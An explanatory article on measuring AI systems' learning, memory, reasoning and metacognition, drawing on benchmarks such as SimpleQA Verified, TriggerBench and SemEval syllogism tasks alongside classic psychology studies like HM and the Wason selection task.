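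Each system ran twice, once with its past experience and once starting afresh on every question. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its whole history in context, had the highest gain from experience, 25.4%, which is equivalent to raising a score of 40 out of 100 to about 55. Agents often stuck to an early belief even after feedback showed it was wrong.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems, and their results mostly support this. Sonnet's gain fell to 18.2% when it kept notes instead, and the most expensive system, which maintained a playbook of lessons, gained only 8.6% with GPT-5.4. But Mem0, which picks out memories and retrieves the relevant ones, gained as much with GPT-5.4 as the full history did (about 20%). The tasks also had only tens of problems each, and over months of work the full history would eventually outgrow the context.

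Agents have since done much better at one form of trial and error. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles with unstated rules, but only with a special test setup.

### Learning over a series of jobs

*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, has 120 tasks based on professional work, each with five levels. An agent has to pass each level to reach the next. In one task, the agent reviews fixes to a computer chip's design, then uses its findings to diagnose a bug, adapt the fixes, check their security and write a notice for customers. The models' weights stayed fixed, but agents could carry notes and skills from one task to another.

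The best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of levels and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks. Failing a level ends the task, and every later level then counts as failed too. If a system had a 75% chance of passing each level it reached, it would pass

(0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + 0.75⁴ + 0.75⁵) / 5 ≈ 46%

of all levels and finish 0.75⁵ ≈ 24% of tasks, which is close to the actual result. So the best system probably passed about three-quarters of the levels it attempted.

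That pass rate doesn't measure how much the system learned. A system that was already good at the work could score well without learning anything from earlier levels. One that learned a lot might show no improvement, because later levels are meant to be harder. Feedback and a second attempt raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but some of that gain may have come from the extra attempt alone.

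The test allows a better comparison, in which testers start an agent at level four with the necessary files and see whether it does worse than one that completed the earlier levels. *EmbodiedCLBench (2026)*, a test for agents that act in a physical environment, includes a similar comparison. Agents attempt advanced tasks either without preparation or after completing two related basic ones.

The main results of *CL-bench*, *Continual Learning Bench* and *Continual Learning Exam* compare AI systems with one another and include no human scores, so they don't show a system's percentile among people. The three tests also focus on learning from instruction and experience, and largely leave out learning by watching others.

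### A head start from training

The framework requires people and systems to get the same instructions and examples, but this doesn't equalise what they knew beforehand. In the invented-language lesson, a person and a language model see the same three sentences, yet the comparison may not be fair because the model has already been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

Whether a learning score should count the head start that prior knowledge gives depends on what the score is for. Someone who speaks Spanish will usually learn Italian faster than someone who speaks only English, which matters to an employer who needs an Italian speaker by the summer. But it doesn't show that the Spanish speaker is better at learning languages in general, or would have the same advantage with Japanese. The framework evaluates what a system can do, which favours counting the head start.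 It also aims to measure general ability, though, and for that purpose it matters more how well a system learns things unlike what it already knows.

Testing without the lesson as a control doesn't remove the model's head start from having seen similar rules. Turkish, for example, has a verb ending for events that the speaker only heard about. A model has probably been trained on descriptions of it, while most English speakers have never come across one. Without the lesson, both would have to guess what "-os" means, but the pattern would be less new to the model. Testers could add a rule that is unlikely to exist in any real language, such as an ending that depends on whether the sentence has an odd or even number of words. If the model's lead over people shrank sharply on that rule, much of the original lead probably came from familiarity.

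Prior knowledge can also interfere with learning, as it did for the small models that kept using the usual meanings of words. Some material in *CL-bench* deliberately contradicts real facts, which could hinder a model trained on those facts more than a person who never knew them.

Testers could also vary the number of examples and record how many each learner needs, since a single score after a long lesson can hide a large difference in learning speed. They would also need to decide when to ask the questions. Right after the lesson, a model still has every sentence in its context, so people should be allowed to keep the sheet in front of them. If the testers took the sheet away and asked the questions a week later, a person might remember some of the language, while a model with fixed weights and no notes would have to learn it again.

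## Memory

Burnell and colleagues divide memory, the ability to keep track of information over time, into five parts. Semantic memory covers facts and general knowledge, from how objects fall to contract law. Episodic memory covers particular events, including their order, where things were and how they looked or sounded. Procedural memory stores the patterns of action behind a skill such as typing. Prospective memory is remembering to do something when a cue arrives, such as buying milk on reaching the shop. Forgetting is the ability to discard information that is wrong, outdated or irrelevant. The framework counts working memory as an executive function rather than as part of memory.

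### How much, how long and how accurately

Psychologists more often divide memory into short-term and long-term stores, and the case of Henry Molaison strongly supports this division. In 1953 the American surgeon William Scoville treated Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy, by removing parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus on each side. Molaison is the HM who later learned to trace a star in a mirror. When the psychologist Brenda Milner tested him in 1955, his IQ was 112, but he scored only 67 on a memory scale with an average of 100. He thought it was still March 1953. Yet he once kept the number 584 in mind for 15 minutes by working out a scheme for remembering it. A minute or so after his attention moved on, he had forgotten the number and didn't know that anyone had given him one.

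Burnell and colleagues leave out these two stores because they are features of the human brain. They would instead measure how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately. These measures would still detect HM's problem if testers used more than one delay, because he would score normally after ten seconds but very poorly after an hour.

The same precaution matters for AI systems. A model's context can hold a very long document word for word, but only until the conversation ends. Its weights hold far more information for longer, but less exactly. The framework doesn't specify how to combine the three measures into one score. The delay the testers choose therefore determines whether a system that can recite a 500-page report for a few hours ranks above a person who remembers its main argument ten years later.

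### Facts without events, and events without facts

HM's case is weaker evidence for separating semantic from episodic memory than his fame might suggest. He kept most of the general knowledge he had before his 1953 operation, but he then had great difficulty learning new facts as well as remembering new events. He picked up only fragments, such as a few details about people who became famous after the operation.

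Better evidence comes from people with much earlier damage. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three people in their teens and early twenties who had had hippocampal damage since childhood. Their hippocampi were between 43% and 61% of the average healthy size, according to *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, and the nearby cortex looked unaffected. They had severe trouble remembering events, but according to *Slowly learned but not forgotten*, they had reached normal levels of intelligence, literacy and general knowledge.

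Psychologists call this condition developmental amnesia. *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* describes children who forget birthday parties and conversations and lose their way in familiar places. One of the original three, known as Jon, attended a normal school until he was 18. At 28 he had a verbal IQ of 108 and normal scores for vocabulary and comprehension, according to *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology*. He scored normally on some tests of recognising things he had seen before, but very badly when he had to recall them unaided.

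Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018), in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, call it a conundrum that patients like Jon acquire knowledge that draws on events they can't remember. One explanation is that the hippocampus matters for memory of events but very little for memory of facts. *Semantic Processing Impairment in Patients with Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* contrasts this with a rival theory that the hippocampus and the cortex around it serve both. Evidence for the rival theory comes partly from people like HM, who suffered brain damage as adults and had trouble with both kinds of memory.

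Age may explain the difference, since a child's brain might find another way to learn facts, or years of repetition at school might make up for slow learning. Accounts differ on when the damage happened. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* dates one of the three injuries to birth and the others to ages 4 and 9, while *Slowly learned but not forgotten* dates two of them to birth. An injury at age 4 would make the case less striking, because a four-year-old already knows thousands of words.

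Semantic dementia is the reverse case, in which people gradually lose general knowledge as the front of the temporal lobes shrinks, usually in middle age or later. Elizabeth Warrington described three such patients in 1975. In 1992 John Hodges and colleagues reported on a woman who, when asked whether she had ever been to America, asked what America was. People with the disease can often still keep appointments, find their way around and remember what they did last week.

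Kim Graham and colleagues (2000) found that their patients could recognise a picture they had seen earlier even when they no longer knew what the object in it was. The patients did badly when the test picture showed a different object of the same kind, such as another model of telephone. So people can remember an event without knowing what the things in it are, but that knowledge normally helps.

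The two conditions make a good double dissociation, but they aren't perfectly matched. Developmental amnesia stops people from forming new memories of events, while semantic dementia destroys knowledge they already had. People with semantic dementia also tend to remember recent events better than distant ones, so their episodic memory isn't fully intact.

### When a memory failure is a learning failure

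The framework treats failing to take in new information as a failure of learning, and losing it later as a failure of memory. The well-known amnesia patient HM had both problems. He knew a lot from before his 1953 brain surgery but could add little to it afterward, which is a failure of learning. But he could repeat a new fact right after hearing it and then lost it, which is a failure of memory. The classification therefore depends on how soon after hearing a fact he was tested.

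Testing a system twice roughly separates learning from memory. Suppose system A gets 90 of 100 new facts right just after a lesson and 60 a week later, while system B gets 60 and then 57. A learned more, but B seems to have the better memory because it kept 95% of what it learned, compared with 67% for A. However, the 60 facts B learned may have been the easy ones, which are probably also the easiest to remember. A fairer comparison would use only the facts that both systems got right at first.

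Nobody can do this for facts that a model met in training, because there was no test straight afterwards. If a model gets a date of birth wrong, it may never have stored the date, or it may have stored it and failed to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates these possibilities by asking for the same fact in several ways. If a model can complete the original sentence when given the text around it, that suggests it has stored the fact. The researchers then use plain questions with little context, multiple-choice questions, and reversed questions, like asking who was born on a date instead of when someone was born. They conclude that the bottleneck is recall. Jon had a similar difficulty, but with events.

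The framework counts existing knowledge as memory, which makes the boundary harder to draw. A system would score lower on memory if its training data lacked a fact, even though it had not forgotten anything.

### Recalling facts

Burnell and colleagues cite two benchmarks as useful tests of world knowledge. One is *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), which cut a set of 4,326 questions from OpenAI to 1,000. The original set had many faults, including wrong answers and 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The remaining questions are still obscure. One is about the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, and another is about how many games a basketball player played in one college season.

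The official score combines *c*, the share of all questions that a model gets right, with *a*, the share it gets right among those it attempts:

score = 2ca / (c + a).

A model that attempts 600 of the 1,000 questions and gets 480 right has c = 0.48 and a = 0.80, and scores 60%. If it also guessed at the other 400 and got 40 right, c and a would both be 0.52 and its score would fall to 52%, even though it answered more questions correctly. The score therefore partly reflects how cautious a model is.

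On its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Epoch AI uses a different method and reports only the share of questions answered correctly. Since August 2026 it has also told models to guess. Without that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 64% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. Telling models to guess measures memory better, because a model that declines may know the answer.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents four tests, of which Parametric is the closest to pure memory. It has 2,104 questions with answers in Wikipedia, and models can't use search. Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% right, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%. Differences in caution may explain some of the gap, since other Claude models often declined to answer Epoch AI's questions.

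Scores on both tests have risen. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led FACTS Parametric with 78.9%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

Neither set of results includes human scores, but very few adults could give Mohammed Racim's date of birth from memory, so leading models would almost certainly be near the top of the human range. Recalling such facts is weak evidence of ability in the rest of semantic memory, which in the framework includes commonsense knowledge of causes, time, space and how objects behave. A system could know thousands of birth dates and still be wrong about what happens when someone tilts a full glass. To rank systems against people, testers would need questions that ordinary adults get right about half the time.

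Half of the questions in FACTS Parametric are private, while all of those in SimpleQA Verified are public. Epoch AI suspects that one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, was trained on SimpleQA Verified. Such a model would remember the answers, but its score would no longer indicate how many other facts it knows, which is the reason for asking 1,000 questions.

### Remembering a long conversation

For an AI assistant, the nearest thing to episodic memory is remembering what happened in earlier conversations. LoCoMo, a 2024 benchmark by Adyasha Maharana and colleagues, has questions about conversations of up to 35 sessions. People scored about 88 out of 100, far above the models of the time. LongMemEval, by Di Wu and colleagues, has 500 questions, some of which depend on several conversations or involve facts that have since changed.

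A newer result suggests that picking out a single detail is no longer difficult for models. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked models direct questions about something mentioned earlier in a conversation, such as where a cello was. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered at least 98% of them correctly even when the conversation ran to 100,000 tokens.

This is a fairly easy version of the task because the conversation was still in the model's context, each answer was a single fact, and the added text was about unrelated matters. Episodic memory in the framework also includes the order of events and the positions of things within them. Asking which of two similar meetings came first, or what was on the table at each, would test more of it. So would starting a new session in which the system had only the notes it had saved.

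### Remembering to act

People can remember a plan and still miss the moment to carry it out. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) adopts four stages from research on people: forming an intention, retaining it, starting to act on it at the right time, and carrying it out. A question such as "What did you plan to buy?" tests only whether someone has retained the intention, and it supplies the cue they were supposed to notice.

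Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models formatting instructions and then added other work. Llama-3.3-70B followed 88.9% of the instructions with no extra work, and 70.4% when it also had five maths problems. Models rarely broke the instruction to avoid commas, which applies throughout an answer, but often failed to end with a required phrase. Adding a single maths problem lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate on the ending phrase by 50 percentage points, but only six prompts tested this, so the drop amounts to three prompts per run.

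When Mittal highlighted the instruction and repeated a reminder at the end, the models followed it at least 90% of the time. The comparison overstates how much the reminder helped, because these prompts also dropped the original writing task, which left the models with less to do. A reminder also replaces part of what prospective memory is supposed to do.

*TriggerBench* has longer gaps and less obvious cues. In one scenario, the user mentions putting a cello in the boot of a taxi, chats about other things, and later writes "I've arrived." The model should then remind the user about the cello. Some of the 1,265 tasks add a distracting request at the crucial moment. In 289 others, the danger has passed or the user's action is harmless, so the model should stay silent.

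The table includes an imaginary system that always gives the reminder. The last column gives equal weight to speaking up and staying silent.

| System | Reminder needed | No reminder needed | Overall | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 94.9% | 43.9% | 83.2% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 78.5% | 62.6% | 74.9% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.6% | 82.7% | 51.8% | 62.7% |
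| Always reminds | 100% | 0% | 77.2% | 50% |

A model that gave a reminder every time would score 77.2%, so GPT-5.2's overall score is less impressive than it looks. If cases that call for a reminder and cases that don't count equally, GPT-5.2 does no better than the Qwen model. Reminding too often isn't good evidence of memory, though it may still be better in an assistant than reminding too rarely, since a needless reminder wastes only a few seconds.

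GPT-4o's success at giving reminders fell from over 90% when it saw only the relevant messages to under 40% in conversations of 100,000 tokens, though it answered direct questions almost perfectly over the same range. So it had the information but failed to connect it with the cue. Systems that search stored messages for relevant ones can also miss the connection, because "I've arrived" has no words in common with the remark about the cello. GPT-4.1 scored 60.0% overall with the whole conversation in context, but 51.6% when it relied on such a search.

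Most of these tasks don't strictly fit the framework's definition of prospective memory, which concerns a *planned* action. The user never asked for a reminder, so the model has to remember the cello and also work out that a reminder would be useful. Zhang and colleagues also tested versions in which the user asked for a reminder. GPT-4.1's success rose from 57.4% to 100% in scenarios like the cello one, and from 31.5% to 80.6% in conversations of 40,000 tokens. These versions are closer to the framework's definition, and GPT-4.1 did quite well on them, at least until the conversation grew long or it had to handle a competing request.

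### Discarding what no longer applies

Burnell and colleagues list forgetting as an ability because outdated information takes up space and interferes with recalling current information. They also count it as a failure when a system loses something it should have kept. Someone who moved house last year, for example, needs to recall the new postcode without the old one repeatedly coming to mind.

Psychologists study this with experiments on directed forgetting. People study a list of words, are told they can forget it, and then study a second list. They usually recall less of the first list and more of the second than people told to remember both. The better recall of the second list suggests that forgetting can be useful.

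A test of forgetting in AI systems would need to check for its benefit as well as the loss of information. Testers could tell an assistant about forty customers, change ten of the addresses, then have it send parcels. It should use the ten new addresses and still know the other thirty, since a system could also get rid of the outdated ones by wiping everything. Testers could compare its errors and costs with those of a system that only ever received the current addresses. If the two performed equally well, the old addresses would be doing no harm.

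They would also have to decide whether the system should be unable to recall an old address. The framework's definition refers to removing information, which suggests that the system should be unable to recall it. But a good assistant might keep the old address in case a parcel goes astray, and use it only when someone asks. Since the framework concerns what a system accomplishes and not how, it would make more sense to penalise a system for making errors than for storing old information, unless someone has asked for that information to be deleted.

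LongMemEval's questions about changed facts test part of this, as do the *TriggerBench* tasks in which the danger has passed. But GPT-5.2's 43.9% on tasks that need no reminder may have little to do with memory. The model may retain the information that the user has restored a security setting and still mention it as a precaution. Asking it directly whether the setting is still off would show whether it had kept track of the change.

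Procedural memory seems to have the fewest tests of its own. A direct test would have a system practise an unfamiliar skill until it reached a fixed standard, then measure how much of the skill remained after a delay. Researchers did this with HM and found that he could still do mirror tracing a year later. Some continual-learning benchmarks come close because they let agents save procedures and use them in later tasks. But they score only the finished work, so an agent that does well may have kept the skill or worked it out again.

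## Reasoning

Burnell and colleagues list five kinds of reasoning.

| Kind | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive | Working out what must be true if the premises are true | Every square has four sides and this is a square, so it has four sides |
| Inductive | Drawing a general conclusion from particular cases | The bus has come late every day this month, so it usually comes late |
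| Abductive | Finding the most likely explanation | The street is wet but the roofs are dry, so a street cleaner probably went past |
| Analogical | Using what is true of one thing to draw conclusions about a similar one | A drug works against one virus, so it may work against a close relative |
| Mathematical | Doing calculations, including arithmetic and algebra | If 3x + 2 = 14, then x = 4 |

Deduction is the easiest of the first four types of reasoning to score, because true premises guarantee the conclusion. Abduction is probably the hardest, because several explanations can fit the same evidence. A wet street, for example, could be the result of rain or a burst pipe. Problem solving covers more advanced mathematics and fluid reasoning, which means finding patterns in unfamiliar problems.

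### Four cards and a rule

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason introduced the selection task, which tests deduction. In one version, four cards each have a number on one side and a letter on the other, and the sides facing up show 7, 8, D and d. Participants are asked which cards they have to turn over to check the rule that a card with an odd number has an uppercase letter on its other side.

The answer is 7 and d. The 7 would break the rule if it had a lowercase letter on the back, and the d would break it if it had an odd number. The D can't break it, because the rule allows even numbers to have uppercase letters too. People typically choose 7 and D. Fewer than 10% choose exactly the right two, according to *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026).

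People are much better at checking whether a rule has been broken when the rule is about what someone may do. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students whom they would check to enforce a legal drinking age. About 73% correctly chose the person drinking beer and the person who was under age, but none solved a version with letters and numbers.

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak showed in 1985 that familiarity doesn't fully explain this. They used a rule with no familiar content, "If one is to take action 'A', then one must first satisfy precondition 'P'." About 61% of people solved the problem with this rule, compared with 19% for an arbitrary rule about cards. They proposed that people have general rules for permissions. One of these, "if the precondition is not satisfied, the action must not be taken", leads directly to the card people usually miss.

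In 1990 Jackson and Griggs argued that the permission version's wording had helped, because it stated that someone "has not fulfilled precondition P" and told people to look for violations. Kroger, Cheng and Holyoak (1993), in *Evoking the Permission Schema*, gave an arbitrary rule the same two advantages and found no improvement. They also noticed that Jackson and Griggs had made a mistake by replacing "has not fulfilled precondition P" with "has fulfilled precondition Q". Someone who has fulfilled Q may have fulfilled P as well, so people who didn't choose that card weren't necessarily wrong.

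The framework defines reasoning partly as applying logical principles. These experiments suggest that people often apply less general principles, which work for permissions but not for arbitrary rules of the same logical form. Burnell and colleagues cite the 1985 paper only as evidence that the structure of a task can raise or lower scores.

### The general and the tumour

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, used a medical puzzle to study analogy. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors can't operate on. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue on the way to it, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong enough to destroy tissue only where they meet.

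Before trying the puzzle, some students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road would blow up a large force but let small groups through, so the general splits the army and sends a small group down each road. Other students read about a general who sends troops down the same roads to put on an impressive parade. The solution is the same, but this general's problem is much less like the doctor's.

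| Story | Students who proposed the converging rays |
|---|---|
| Attack on the fortress | 76% of 47 |
| Parade | 49% of 45 |
| None | 8% of 50 |

The researchers had told both story groups that the story might contain hints. In other experiments, people read the story without this advice, and far fewer found the solution. People can therefore fail to notice an analogy that they could apply well if prompted.

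In the framework, analogical reasoning includes both identifying a similarity between situations and using it. Putting two situations side by side and asking what follows tests only the second part. To test the first, evaluators could hide a useful story among several irrelevant ones without mentioning that any of them might help.

### Whether logic depends on language

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* contrasts the view that language is at least partly the medium of thought with the view that it mainly communicates thoughts people form without it. If deduction needs language, reasoning will be hard to separate from the language skills that the framework lists under perception and generation.

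Imaging studies suggest that language matters more at some stages of deduction than at others. According to *Seeing inferences*, activity in a part of the left frontal lobe that includes Broca's area, which is important for language, helps predict whether people grasp the logical structure of the premises, even if they then draw the wrong conclusion. Activity in a neighbouring area predicts whether they reason correctly. People may use language to understand the premises but not to draw the conclusion.

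*Deductive‐reasoning brain networks*, which pooled imaging results, found that the core regions for deduction include the left frontal area involved in language. This conflicts with earlier claims that the core is independent of language. But the analysis also mentions an experiment by Coetzee and Monti in which temporarily inhibiting Broca's area disrupted language processing but not reasoning. The experiment is better evidence than a scan, though it is only half of a double dissociation.

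Deduction may also be several abilities in the brain rather than one. *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* reviews a proposal that deductive arguments of the form "all As are Bs" and "if A, then B" depend on different areas on the left side of the brain, while arguments such as "A is to the left of B" depend on areas on the right side.

### A list that passes every syllogism test

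The framework's exclusion of automatic pattern matching from reasoning is hard to enforce, as syllogisms show. A syllogism is a simple deduction with two premises and a conclusion, such as "All birds have feathers; robins are birds; therefore robins have feathers." It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are.

Each of the three statements in a syllogism is one of four types (all, none, some, or some are not), and there are four ways to arrange the terms in the premises, so there are only 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible forms. Suppose one system checks each syllogism by looking for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Another looks up the answer in a list of all 256 forms, each marked valid or invalid. Both get every question right. The second seems to be matching patterns, but under the framework's rule of judging what a system does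 and not how it does it, the two deserve the same mark.

Changing the wording of a syllogism catches cruder shortcuts, such as remembering particular examples or accepting any conclusion that sounds true. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) made three variants of each of 40 syllogisms: one with nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons", one with the premises in reverse order, and one with both changes. A system that uses either shortcut should do worse on the nonsense versions. The system with the list would do just as well, because its list contains logical forms, not words.

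Tests with longer arguments are harder to pass this way. If each premise links one term to the next, every additional premise multiplies the number of forms by eight, because it can be any of four types of statement with its two terms in either order. With 20 premises there are 4 × 8²⁰ forms, or about 4.6 quintillion, far too many to list. The system could still use its short list by combining two premises, then combining the result with the third, and so on, but applying rules step by step like this is hard to distinguish from reasoning.

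People also rely on stored answers. Most adults know that 7 × 8 is 56 without calculating it, and they would get full marks on a test of mathematical reasoning that asked for it. A question such as 67 × 84 makes a stored answer less likely. Excluding stored answers from reasoning is therefore more useful for choosing test questions than for deciding which systems reason.

Examining a system's internal workings could help, but the framework avoids depending on this, and the results can be ambiguous. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites research suggesting that language models learn ways of reasoning that don't depend on content, but their knowledge of the world interferes. The UFAL-CUNI system avoids this interference by having a language model translate each syllogism into logical notation and a separate program decide whether it is valid. The framework would credit the whole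 system with the deduction, although the language model only translates.

### When the conclusion sounds true

The argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion but is invalid, because the same reasoning would show that mice are flowers. People tend to accept such arguments and to reject valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. Psychologists call this belief bias. It is one of several content effects, in which the subject of a problem changes how well people reason about it.

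In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) found that both people and language models reasoned more accurately when a problem's content supported the logic. They used syllogisms, the selection task and a third test of inference. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that later research found similar effects in other kinds of logical inference.

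The best models now rarely make this mistake on syllogisms. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of 14 models that Poddar and colleagues tested, got 99.6% right. Its accuracy was only 0.9 percentage points higher when logic and believability agreed than when they conflicted. Three other models had gaps below 2 points.

The weaker models had large gaps, up to 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B, but most of that gap probably comes from a tendency to call arguments invalid rather than from belief bias. The researchers grouped nonsense conclusions with unbelievable ones. As a result, 64 of the 82 cases in which logic and belief agreed were invalid arguments, compared with only 20 of the 78 in which they conflicted. A model that always answered "invalid", regardless of content, would therefore show a gap of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, which would by itself produce a gap of about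 43 points.

A competition in 2026 tried to discourage content effects by penalising them. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes its 960 syllogisms, which were balanced for validity and believability, and its formula:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)).

If the content effect is in percentage points, a system with 98% accuracy and an effect of 2 points scores 98 / (1 + ln 3), or about 47. A system that answers "valid" every time has 50% accuracy and no content effect, so it scores 50. The formula can penalise accurate systems too heavily, according to UFAL-CUNI's paper.

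Telling a model to think step by step doesn't reliably remove the bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models often wrote seemingly logical arguments for whichever answer was more plausible. In Poddar and colleagues' tests, the instruction corrected 374 wrong answers but changed 389 right answers to wrong ones.

### The selection task in recent models

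Abe and colleagues gave models 160 selection problems, half with rules about duties or prohibitions and half with arbitrary rules. A model had to choose both correct cards and no others. Every model did better on the problems about duties and prohibitions, as people do. The first four models in the table are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering.

| Model | Duties and prohibitions | Arbitrary rules |
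|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% |

The smaller gpt-oss model had scored 99.5% on Poddar and colleagues' syllogisms. Two tests of deduction can therefore give very different results for the same model. All of these models have downloadable weights, and the leading commercial models may do better.

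Abe and colleagues also tried to find out why models choose the wrong cards. One possibility is confirmation bias, a preference for cards that could support the rule. Another is matching bias, a preference for cards that the rule mentions. Adding "not" to the rule makes it possible to tell the two apart. If the rule says that a card with an odd number does *not* have an uppercase letter, 7 and D become the correct choices. People still tend to choose them, so they get the right answer by matching the words.

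The researchers conclude that matching bias fits the models' errors better, but the evidence for reasoning models is weak. Three of the four made almost no errors on rules about duties and prohibitions, and on arbitrary rules they chose wrong cards slightly more often when the cards didn't match the words in the rule.

Confirmation bias did appear when models had to revise a conclusion given new evidence. *DERELAB* (2026) tested reasoning that allows for exceptions, as when someone assumes that a bird can fly and then learns that it is a penguin. It found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task. GPT-5.1's bias was nearly four times as large on one kind of task as on the other. Turning on extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. Reasoning before answering therefore seems to help here, but a model that does well on syllogisms may still fail to revise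 a conclusion when it should.

### The dispute over analogy

Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that language models could solve a wide range of analogy problems without training on examples of the task. Some problems used strings of letters, such as "if 'abc' becomes 'abd', what does 'ijk' become?", where the answer is "ijl". Critics replied that such problems might resemble text in the models' training data, and proposed testing them with a shuffled alphabet.

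Suppose a made-up alphabet begins m, q, d, t, h, v. If "mqd" becomes "mqt", what should "dth" become? The answer is "dtv", because v follows h in this alphabet. Someone who falls back on the usual alphabet will answer "dti".

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave people and GPT models altered problems of this kind. On simple problems, people still did well, but the models' scores dropped sharply. On more complex ones, both did poorly even with the original versions. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had responded to earlier criticism with evidence that models can also solve problems with a shuffled alphabet.

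A wrong answer doesn't necessarily show a failure of analogy. The system also has to keep track of an unfamiliar order, so testers should first check whether it can identify which letter follows h. Some wrong answers are also reasonable. "Dtt" follows the rule "change the last letter to t", which fits the example. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports that applying an alternative rule was the most common type of error people made, accounting for 38.6% of their errors.

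Later research has not settled the dispute. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) found that models internally represent the relations that analogous stories share, even when the stories have few words in common. This is evidence against the idea that models only match words. But *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) cites evidence that models do poorly when an analogy isn't apparent on the surface, and says it is unclear whether they form abstract concepts or use sophisticated pattern matching. Lewis and Mitchell's results are from 2024, so they don't show how current models would do.

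### Above the median and often wrong

The framework compares systems with people, who do badly on some of these tasks. If people answer fewer than 10% of arbitrary selection problems correctly on average, the median person must get fewer than 20% right, because otherwise the top half alone would bring the average to at least 10%. With a score of 40%, gpt-oss-20b would do much better than the median person but still get most of the problems wrong.

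Testers could make the reasoning score more informative by reporting accuracy next to the percentile. Someone who wants an AI system to check whether a contract allows a payment cares more about how often the system is right than how many people it outperforms.

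## Metacognition

An AI system that answers 90% of questions about contracts correctly is more useful if it can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. This skill is part of metacognition, which Burnell and colleagues divide into knowledge, monitoring and control.

The framework divides metacognition into knowledge, monitoring and control. Metacognitive knowledge is a system's knowledge of its own limitations, how it learns, what it has in memory and how it tends to behave. A student revising for an exam has this kind of knowledge if she knows that she tends to forget dates. Monitoring includes estimating how likely an answer is to be right, noticing errors and judging where a piece of information came from. The student is monitoring when she realises that she hasn't learned a chapter. Control covers correcting errors and choosing how to study, as when she rereads that chapter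 instead of one she already knows.

Metacognitive knowledge and control overlap with other abilities. Burnell and colleagues note that self-knowledge could count as a special case of knowledge about the world, and that control is sometimes considered an executive function. The case for a separate ability is therefore strongest for monitoring, and most of the research concerns one part of it, confidence in one's answers.

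### Calibrated but unable to tell

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% sure. zxsimon describes the usual measure, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Here are 100 made-up answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 10 (50%) | 5 points |
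| 75% | 40 | 26 (65%) | 10 points |
| 95% | 40 | 32 (80%) | 15 points |

Larger groups count for more, so the calibration error is

0.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 11 percentage points.

A system can reduce this error to zero without distinguishing its wrong answers from its right ones. Each of the three systems below gives 100 answers, 70 of them correct.

| System | Confidence and results | Calibration error | Sensitivity |
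|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% sure of all 100 (70 right) | 0 | 50% |
| B | 90% sure of 60 (54 right), 40% sure of 40 (16 right) | 0 | 79% |
| C | 99% sure of 60 (54 right), 90% sure of 40 (16 right) | 25 points | 79% |

Sensitivity here is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. System A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to check. System C's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as B's does, even though C is badly overconfident.

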